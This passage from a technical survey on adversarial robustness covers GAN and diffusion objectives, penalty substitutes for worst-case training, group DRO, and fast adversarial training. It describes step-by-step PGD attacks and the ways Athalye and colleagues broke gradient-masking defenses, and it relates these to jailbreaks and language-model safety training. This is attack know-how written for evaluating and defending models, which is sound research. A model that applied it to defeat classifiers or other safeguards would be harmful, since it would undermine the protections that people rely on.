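| FFHQ faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
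| FFHQ faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.39 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 2.87 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

This is good evidence that GANs got their reputation for being untrainable partly because of bad losses. It is weaker evidence that GANs are better than diffusion models, since the diffusion models in the table date from 2023 or earlier and Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text prompts. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, R3GAN covered slightly less of the data's variety than many diffusion models, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63. R3GAN's loss accounts for only a little of the gain in quality. In shorter trial runs on faces, the loss improved the FID of a stripped-down older GAN from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modern network design then improved it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that stable training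 made the redesign possible.

### Diffusion and the known target

Diffusion models have no discriminator at all. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a real image x₀, mixed it with random noise ε, and trained a network to say what the noise was. At noise level t, a fixed schedule sets a number ᾱ between 0 and 1, and the noisy image and the loss are

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\big]$$

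For example, if a pixel has value 0.5, the noise is −1 and ᾱ = 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. The network receives −0.2 and the noise level, and should predict the noise, −1. If it predicts −0.7, its loss is 0.09. To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 1,000 steps in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

This is ordinary regression, so the rotation seen in min-max training disappears. The model reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, better than most published models of the time. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) built on the same kind of loss.

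The target is fixed because the trainer adds the noise and so knows what it was. The noising process has no learned parameters, so the correct answer for a given example stays the same as the network improves. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the best prediction of the noise averages over them. That average gives the direction toward real images. Knowing this direction at every noise level is enough to turn noise into new samples from the data's distribution, which is what the GAN's generator was trained to match.

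### Discriminators return for fast generation

Removing the discriminator made generation slow. A few seconds of high-resolution video could take minutes on a top-end chip. Developers therefore use a process called distillation, which trains fast models to produce in one or a few steps what a diffusion model produces in many.

With squared error alone, the fast model's images tend to be blurry. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to limited capacity, since a model with fewer steps cannot reproduce the slow model's exact outputs. When the fast model can't determine which of several sharp images is the target, their average minimizes the expected squared error. A discriminator rejects the average because it doesn't look like a real photograph, but accepts any of the sharp images. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys many such methods,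 some of which compare the fast model's output with real data and others with the slow model's samples.

Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, used this approach to make two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in a single step. The generator and discriminator each had 8 billion parameters. Training collapsed when they started the game from the original diffusion model, so they first distilled it with squared error and used the blurry result as the starting point. They also needed a version of R1 that takes less compute, which penalizes the discriminator for scoring a real sample differently from a slightly noisy copy. Without this penalty, the generator soon produced solid-color outputs.

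Human raters then compared the fast model with the original running for 25 steps. The scores below are the share of comparisons the fast model won minus the share it lost.

| One step against 25 steps | Visual fidelity | Structural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Images | +37.2% | −13.1% |
| Video | +10.4% | −38.5% |

The discriminator improved texture, color and detail, but objects and bodies were malformed more often. Seven other one-step image models scored worse than their 25-step originals on both measures.

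The discriminator's input matters as well as how hard it trains. In *AAD-1*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate video piece by piece. A discriminator that judges each frame from the preceding ones can miss gradual decay, because every frame looks plausible given the last even as the video freezes on its opening image. Their discriminator takes in the complete clip and gives it one score, and the freezing returned when they removed either the full-clip input or the single score.

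Adding an adversary back can improve image quality as well as speed. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from a finished model trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also uses squared error. Ten more epochs with a learned discriminator improved its FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more with squared error left it at 8.64. The gap was much smaller with guidance, a sampling technique that steers images toward the requested class: FID was 2.06 without the discriminator and 1.53 with it. Training with the discriminator from the beginning was slower than regression, so Lin and colleagues recommend starting with regression and adding the adversary afterward. They also warn against using a frozen network to score the images, because the generator can learn to exploit it and leave artifacts. Updating that network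 alongside the generator reduces the problem.

Even so, the discriminator may again turn out to be unnecessary. The best one-step model in *Adversarial Flow Models* scored an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet at 256 × 256. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports a better score of 1.29, using updates derived from the steepest path between two distributions.

### Why the result transfers only in part

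A GAN's discriminator measures the distance between two distributions. Nobody will use it to attack the finished generator, so any other objective with the same solution will work just as well. In safety training, however, the inner loop estimates what an attacker could do, and a small distance between distributions is weak evidence about that.

Suppose a generator matches its data perfectly, except that it produces a forbidden image once in a million draws. A perfect discriminator recognizes that image every time, yet the GAN's inner maximum rises by only about 0.0000007, out of a possible 1.39. But a user who finds the input that produces the image can generate it on every attempt, so the worst-case loss is as high as it can be.

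Stabilizing penalties such as R1 have a related limit. R1 doesn't change the solution of the game because a perfect generator leaves the discriminator with nothing to detect. As Mądry and colleagues' results showed, safety training seldom reaches the equivalent point, where the attacker can find no successful attacks. If the attacker can still succeed, penalizing its strength could change which attacks the defender learns to resist.

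Diffusion's fixed target is even harder to copy in safety training. The right response to a harmful prompt is also known in advance, but an attacker picks a prompt that the developer left out, whereas a diffusion trainer can sample noise at will from a known distribution. The training order of recent image models, which start with regression and add a live opponent at the end, may carry over better. Removing the opponent entirely requires a way to calculate the worst case, or a bound on it, without searching.

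## When the worst case has an exact formula

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra replace the attacker's search and give the exact worst case.

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and predicts from the sign of the total. With weights w, input x and a correct label y of +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x), and a positive margin means a correct answer. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε, every coordinate contributes to the damage separately. The worst attack pushes each one the full distance in whichever direction lowers the margin, and coordinate i then costs ε|wᵢ|:

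$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (1, 1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The margin before the attack is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The worst attack moves the input to (0.9, 1.1, 0.9). The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the margin falls by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 to 1.15, the lowest margin any search could find.

Any loss that falls as the margin rises is highest at this worst-case point, so a developer can put the formula inside the loss and minimize the result. With the usual classification losses, this is a convex problem with only one player. This approach could keep the weights of Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier from repeatedly reversing, as they did when the two sides took turns.

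A different limit on the attacker leads to a different formula. If the attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of 0.1 in any direction, the margin falls by 0.1 × √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 0.23. In general, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the most a change of size 1 can shift the score.

### Matching the penalty to the adversary

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a similar result for regression, where the model predicts numbers. Let A be a table with one row per training example and one column per feature, and let b hold the true values. The adversary may add to each column i any vector of length up to cᵢ. Then

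$$\max_{\Delta}\;\lVert b-(A+\Delta)w\rVert_2 = \lVert b-Aw\rVert_2 + \sum_i c_i|w_i|$$

The triangle inequality shows that the left side cannot exceed the right. The adversary reaches that limit by moving every column along the current error vector, with signs chosen so that the contributions add. For example, if the error vector is (3, 4), the weights are 2 and −1, and each column can move by 0.1, the worst error is 5 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 5.3.

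When all the limits are equal, the right side is the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. The usual lasso squares the error, which only changes the strength of the penalty. The adversary helps explain the zeros, since a feature keeps its weight only if it stays useful under every permitted change. If the adversary instead has one limit on the combined size of all the changes, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of the weights, which rarely produces zeros.

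A support vector machine is a common kind of classifier that minimizes the hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0), plus a penalty on the size of the weights. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that this penalty is exactly the damage from an adversary with a single budget c to divide among all the training examples.

The equality requires data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. Every linear classifier then puts at least one example on the wrong side, where any fall in the margin raises the hinge loss by the same amount. The adversary can raise the total loss by c‖w‖ by using its whole budget on that example, and no other use of the budget raises it more. With separable data, the penalty may overstate the damage. In the three-weight example above, the attack lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.15. Both values exceed 1, so the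 hinge loss stays at zero, but the penalty would still add 0.35.

For safety training, the shared budget is a bigger limitation. With 1,000 examples and a total budget of 1, the adversary can move one example by 1 or all of them by 0.001 each. Someone who tampers with photographs has no shared budget and can alter every photograph. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because separate limits for each example made classifiers too cautious about ordinary noise. The standard support vector machine therefore has an exact guarantee, but against a much weaker adversary than the one image classifiers face.

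Related equivalences turn some robust planning problems in reinforcement learning into penalties, and some adversarially chosen rewards into an imitation loss.

### Nearby data distributions

The adversary can also choose a whole data distribution, as long as it stays close to the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by how far the data must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, studied an adversary that may choose any distribution within a radius α. For a linear classifier, they proved that

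$$\text{worst expected loss} = \text{average training loss} + \alpha\,L\,\lVert w\rVert_*$$

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, meaning its steepest slope as the score changes. The result has three conditions:

- The loss has a finite steepest slope and approaches it at extreme scores, as the hinge loss does.
- Inputs can take any value, however large.
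- The adversary cannot change the labels.

Here the formula holds even for separable data, because the adversary can move a tiny fraction of the data far enough to get past any flat stretch of the loss. Pixel values have a limited range, so for images the formula gives only an upper bound.

For models that are not linear, the penalty depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. Gao and colleagues proved that this penalty approximates the worst case with an error that shrinks faster than the radius, provided the gradient varies smoothly enough. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses similar conditions. The form of the penalty again depends on what the adversary may do. Suppose there are three training examples, where the loss has slopes of 1, 2 and 6, and it is no steeper anywhere else. With a radius of 0.01, the approximate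 damage is:

| Limit on the adversary | Penalty uses | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each example moves by at most 0.01 | Average slope | 0.030 |
| Root-mean-square movement is at most 0.01 | Root-mean-square slope | 0.037 |
| Average movement is at most 0.01 | Steepest slope | 0.060 |

The top row is the usual setting for adversarial training. The bottom row allows the most damage because the adversary can concentrate all its movement where the loss is steepest.

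*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) cautions that the exact formula generally fails for models without a fixed set of parameters. The penalty can also be harder to optimize than the problem it replaces. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that gradient penalties can make a convex problem nonconvex. It suggests using the worst-case loss as a convex substitute for the penalty, whereas usually the penalty replaces the worst-case loss.

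*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies the approximation to language models, replacing the inner maximum with a gradient penalty. The approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples, but only if the radius shrinks like 1/√n. A shrinking radius suits errors caused by limited data, but it is a poor model of a user who rewrites a whole prompt, because the user's options don't narrow as the developer collects more examples.

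### The curvature error in neural networks

For a neural network, the gradient penalty comes from expanding the loss ℓ around an input:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Without the last term, the problem is the same as the linear one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The worst increase is then ε times the gradient's dual norm. With a limit on each coordinate, that norm is the sum of absolute values that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalize, and with a Euclidean limit, it is the gradient's length.

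The last term is the main source of error. Along a direction with slope s and curvature k, an attack of size ε raises the loss by sε + ½kε². With a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 20, the two terms compare as follows:

| Attack size ε | First-order term | Curvature term | Total rise | First-order share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 50% |
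| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 33% |

The slope and curvature terms are equal when ε = 2s/k. Training on the penalty can make the approximation worse, because it reduces the slope but may not reduce the curvature. If training halves the slope from 0.5 to 0.25 and the curvature stays at 20, the penalty falls by 50%, but the actual damage at ε = 0.1 falls by only 17%, from 0.150 to 0.125.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turned this expansion into a condition for safety. Their loss is the output for the best wrong label minus the output for the correct one, so it is negative when the classifier is right. Call the size of the correct label's advantage its lead. No attack of size up to ε can change the answer if

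$$\text{lead} > \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert_* + \omega(\varepsilon)$$

where ω(ε) is the most by which the first-order approximation can underestimate the loss. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, the lead must exceed 0.15. A lead of 0.12 would look safe from the first-order term of 0.05, but the attack would succeed.

A small gradient therefore proves little unless the lead is large and ω is small. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten makes both the gradient and the lead ten times smaller, so the same attacks still work. Networks built from ReLUs, a common component with a sharp bend, can also have a small gradient right next to a steep rise in the loss. If the loss is flat for a distance of 0.01 and then climbs with a slope of 20, the gradient at the image is zero, yet an attack of size 0.1 raises the loss by 1.8.

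Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, so in practice their condition is a rough measure rather than a proof. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalty still achieved its 92% share on ImageNet, which shows that the approximation can be useful, but that evidence came from attacking the finished model.

### A short list of known groups

The inner maximum is also easy to compute when the adversary can only choose among a few groups of examples. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and such a model misclassifies many images of this kind.

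Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid \text{group } g\big]$$

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and gradually raises the weights of groups with high losses. An earlier version that switched to the worst group at every step was sometimes unstable. The gradual version took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, so the inner loop adds little training time here.

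Knowing the exact maximum on the training data did not guarantee good results on new data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognize blond hair, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted almost every training image but scored 41.1% on the worst group of new images. Once every group's training loss is near zero, group DRO has no high-loss group left to emphasize. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, neither method could fit the training data perfectly. Group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

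The natural static proxy is to balance the data before training. A developer can sample every group equally often, or discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and under mild technical conditions, some fixed weighting of the data has group DRO's solution among its minimizers. Finding those weights may require solving the min-max problem first, though, and equal weights are only a guess. For nonconvex losses, no suitable weights may exist. In a simplified version of their counterexample, a developer chooses among three models:

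| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model C has the lowest worst-case loss, but minimizing a weighted average of the group losses never selects it, because either A or B averages 0.5 or less under any weights. In a convex problem, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each group, so C would no longer have the lowest worst-case loss.

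Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues retested the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). The table shows accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their data by equal sampling, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues discarded data. The last column shows how much of group DRO's gain over ordinary training balancing achieved.

| Study and dataset | Ordinary | Balanced | Group DRO | Share |
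|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa, Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 88% |
| Sagawa, CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86% |
| Sagawa, MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | −14% |
| Youbi Idrissi, Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 225% |
| Youbi Idrissi, CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% | 82% |
| Youbi Idrissi, MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 13% |
| Youbi Idrissi, CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% | 122% |

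In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the gap between balancing and group DRO was too large to be noise only on MultiNLI, so the shares above 100% mean little. Balancing by discarding examples took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

In MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and pairs containing words such as "never" are more likely to be contradictions. Those words appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so the shortcut is mild. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that when a shortcut is mild, the benefit of removing it by balancing doesn't make up for the lost data. Group DRO can adjust its group weights based on the observed losses.

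Newer comparisons are mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected more than retraining only a network's last layer on balanced data, but took longer. *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that, on a language task with structured labels, standard DRO reduced the average group loss yet scored 1.4 to 2.1 points below plain fine-tuning on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A lower min-max objective therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. A modified weighting scheme scored 1.1 points above fine-tuning.

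### Unknown and missing groups

All these methods need group labels, at least in the validation data used to choose training settings. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, balancing lost 10.4 points and group DRO lost 14.9. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they have group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all.

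*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets without any group labels. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, such as "blond" and "not blond". Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.3% for balanced sampling, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for retraining the last layer on balanced data. On six of the datasets, choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15 points short.

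Balancing helped mainly on datasets with strong shortcuts or rare classes. When the test data contained groups missing from training, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. A developer who sorts known jailbreaks into groups could face the same problem, because reweighting the old groups adds no examples of a new kind of attack.

A trained model can sometimes reveal groups that are present but unlabeled. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied one fixed disturbance to the training images and recorded which predictions flipped. Predictions flip more often on examples that go against a shortcut, because the network has memorized those examples individually. Rebalancing with the examples flagged this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. True group labels raised it to 85.8%, so the flagged examples achieved 82% of the gain from true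 labels.

### When substitution is justified

| Substitute | Exact | Approximate | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the weights | The model is linear, and the penalty matches the uncertainty set and meets its conditions | The model is linear, but separable data or bounded inputs make the penalty an upper bound | The penalty assumes a shared budget, but the attacker can change every example |
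| Penalty on the gradient | The loss is linear across the whole uncertainty set | Attacks are much smaller than 2s/k | The loss bends sharply within the attacker's reach, or attacks make large changes such as rewording |
| Fixed group weights | The loss is convex, and the weights come from solving the min-max problem | There is no guarantee, but tests on labeled groups show a similar worst-group accuracy | The test groups are missing from the training data |

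A developer can check a gradient penalty by running a strong attack on a sample of inputs after training. If the penalty predicts that the loss will rise by 0.05 and the attack raises it by 0.15, the approximation has failed. A close match is weaker evidence that the approximation holds, because the attack may have missed a worse input.

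## Protecting image classifiers without a full attack loop

Deep image classifiers are too irregular for an exact worst-case formula, so researchers judge cheap substitutes against adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8. For every batch of images, PGD training goes through these steps:

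1. Give each pixel a starting change, either zero or a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and keep only its sign.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount, such as 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut any change larger than 8 back to 8.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's weights on the altered images.

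If a pixel starts with a change of +3 and its gradient stays positive, the change grows to +5, then +7, then +8, where the limit stops it. If the sign then flips, the next step brings it back to +6. With attack size ε and step size α, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x, \delta)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

An attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary weight update. An N-step attack therefore multiplies the compute needed for training by about N + 1. For three steps, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a factor of 3.9, close to the expected 4.

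Much of the time that early adversarial training took was unrelated to the inner loop. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) lists 4,966 minutes for Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training on CIFAR-10. The paper's own seven-step run, with a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, took 69 minutes and reached a higher robust accuracy, although the two runs used different networks.

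### Robust overfitting

Ordinary classifiers seldom get worse when training continues for a long time, but adversarially trained ones often do. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, compared the best robust accuracy during training with the accuracy at the end:

| Dataset | Attack size | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
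| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept falling while the loss on attacked test images rose. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother accuracy curves with lower peaks. Penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than stopping early. Training with extra unlabeled images could do better, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

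Early stopping also accounted for most of the progress that newer methods had reported. TRADES, a refinement of adversarial training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, and plain PGD training reached 56.8% with early stopping. Rice and colleagues chose the PGD checkpoint by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. A developer would need separate validation images to choose the checkpoint.

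A proxy's score relative to min-max training depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. If an undefended model has zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a proxy with 45% achieves 79% of the gain from min-max training at its best checkpoint, but 93% of the gain at its last.

In theory, overfitting is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer on artificial images in which one patch carries the signal and the rest are noise. If the signal is strong enough and the attack is smaller than the signal, the model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. An attack half the size of the signal cuts the exponent in the paper's error bound to a quarter, so a bound of 0.03% on the ordinary error would become about 14% under attack. Real photographs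 don't divide so neatly into signal and noise, so the result doesn't remove the need for early stopping.

### Training on a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step. If the loss were linear across the uncertainty set, this would be the exact worst case. Training on FGSM examples takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues' one-step adversarial training produced no real robustness. Wong and colleagues found that starting each one-step attack from a random perturbation was enough to make the trained models robust at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They tested every model with a 50-step attack from each of 10 random starts.

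| Training attack | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The best one-step run achieved 91% of the gain from seven-step training in 18% of the time. Wong and colleagues called the method as effective as PGD training. That holds when it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published, but not when it is compared with Wong and colleagues' own seven-step run.

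The zeros come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness rather than the slow decline seen in robust overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so anyone watching only that attack would have thought the model had become much more robust.

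Suppose the loss on an image is 0.5, rises to 3 when the pixels change by 4/255, and falls to 0.3 at 8/255. A single attack step of 8/255 skips the peak, so training doesn't penalize it. Steps of 2/255 would land on it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network, whose accuracy dropped sharply under one-step attacks of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

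The one-step attack may help the network identify the correct label, since the attacker uses that label to compute the attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a planted pattern that switches a network's behavior, and treats both as overfitting to a trigger.

### Why random starts help, and when they stop helping

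Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts work by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing a ten-step attack to change every pixel by exactly ε up or down, the only changes FGSM can make. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary ten-step training, so reducing the variety did not reduce robustness.

One explanation for why random starts help single-step training is that they make the attack smaller. With a step of 10/255 and a limit of 8/255, part of the step cancels the random start and the limit cuts off some of the rest, so the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. A smaller attack stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear, so a single step approximates the worst case better. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start scored 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with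 random starts.

As this predicts, random starts also fail against larger perturbations. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the recommended recipe worked up to 9/255 but had zero robust accuracy at 10/255. Longer training can also undo the benefit. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

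Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, compares the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between them is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. GradAlign penalizes a low cosine during training so that a single gradient step still finds a strong attack. It prevented the collapse even for large attacks.

### Newer fixes

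Many later fixes worked only on the datasets where researchers had tuned them. On PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% robust accuracy for two earlier one-step methods that do well on standard benchmarks, and 35.5% for their own method, SORA. They searched for better settings for the earlier methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

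SORA compares two gradients that one-step training already computes, one before the attack step and one after it. When they stop agreeing, the loss has begun to curve, and SORA shortens the step. In one FGSM run, gradient agreement began to drop about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under one-step attacks and accuracy under multi-step attacks. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under a ten-step attack on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

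In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) kept a running average of a network's weights during training, and this average stayed robust even when the network's own robust accuracy collapsed. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. Training therefore does little to move the weights back toward the robust average.

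To fix this, Pan tests the network after every epoch with a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images, and resets the weights to the average if robust accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. The base method also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Results for the other methods come from an existing benchmark.

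| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| One step, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| One step, GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| One step, NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| One step, Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

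Compared with the stronger multi-step standard, Pan's method gets essentially the whole gain in about half the time. NuAT, which also penalizes output differences, does nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but gets only about half the gain on the other two datasets.

The result can depend on when the reset happens. In one run, the network finished at 50.61% with a reset threshold of 8 points. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. Pan's four guarded runs on CIFAR-10 had no lasting collapse, but four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The guard would also have missed the failure in one unguarded run, which lost its robustness on test images while still scoring well on the validation attack.

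### Gradient masking

A collapsed one-step model shows gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't lead an attack to nearby inputs that would fool it. During one collapse in Pan's experiments, a three-step attack measured 86% robust accuracy while a ten-step attack was breaking the network. A proxy that masks gradients can therefore look better than adversarial training only because the test attack misses those inputs.

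Preprocessing outside the network can also mask gradients. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a pixel from 7 to 9 changes its rounded value from 0 to 16, so rounding turns a change of 2 into a change of 16.

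Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on making gradients hard for an attacker to use. They broke six completely and the other partly. For defenses with a step like rounding, they ran the defense normally but computed gradients as though that step were absent. For defenses that randomly change the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

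Large outputs can hide gradients as well. If a network multiplies all its final scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but the probability of the correct label can round to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero. Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, avoided this with a loss based on a ratio of score differences. With z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ as the three highest scores and z₁ belonging to the correct label, it is

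$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- PGD with an automatic step size, using cross-entropy.
- The same method aimed at particular wrong labels, using the ratio loss.
- A search for the smallest change that crosses into a particular wrong label.
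- A random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Because the set is fixed, a defense with an unusual design still needs an attack made for it. This problem is more severe for language models, where no comparable standard suite covers everything a user might write.

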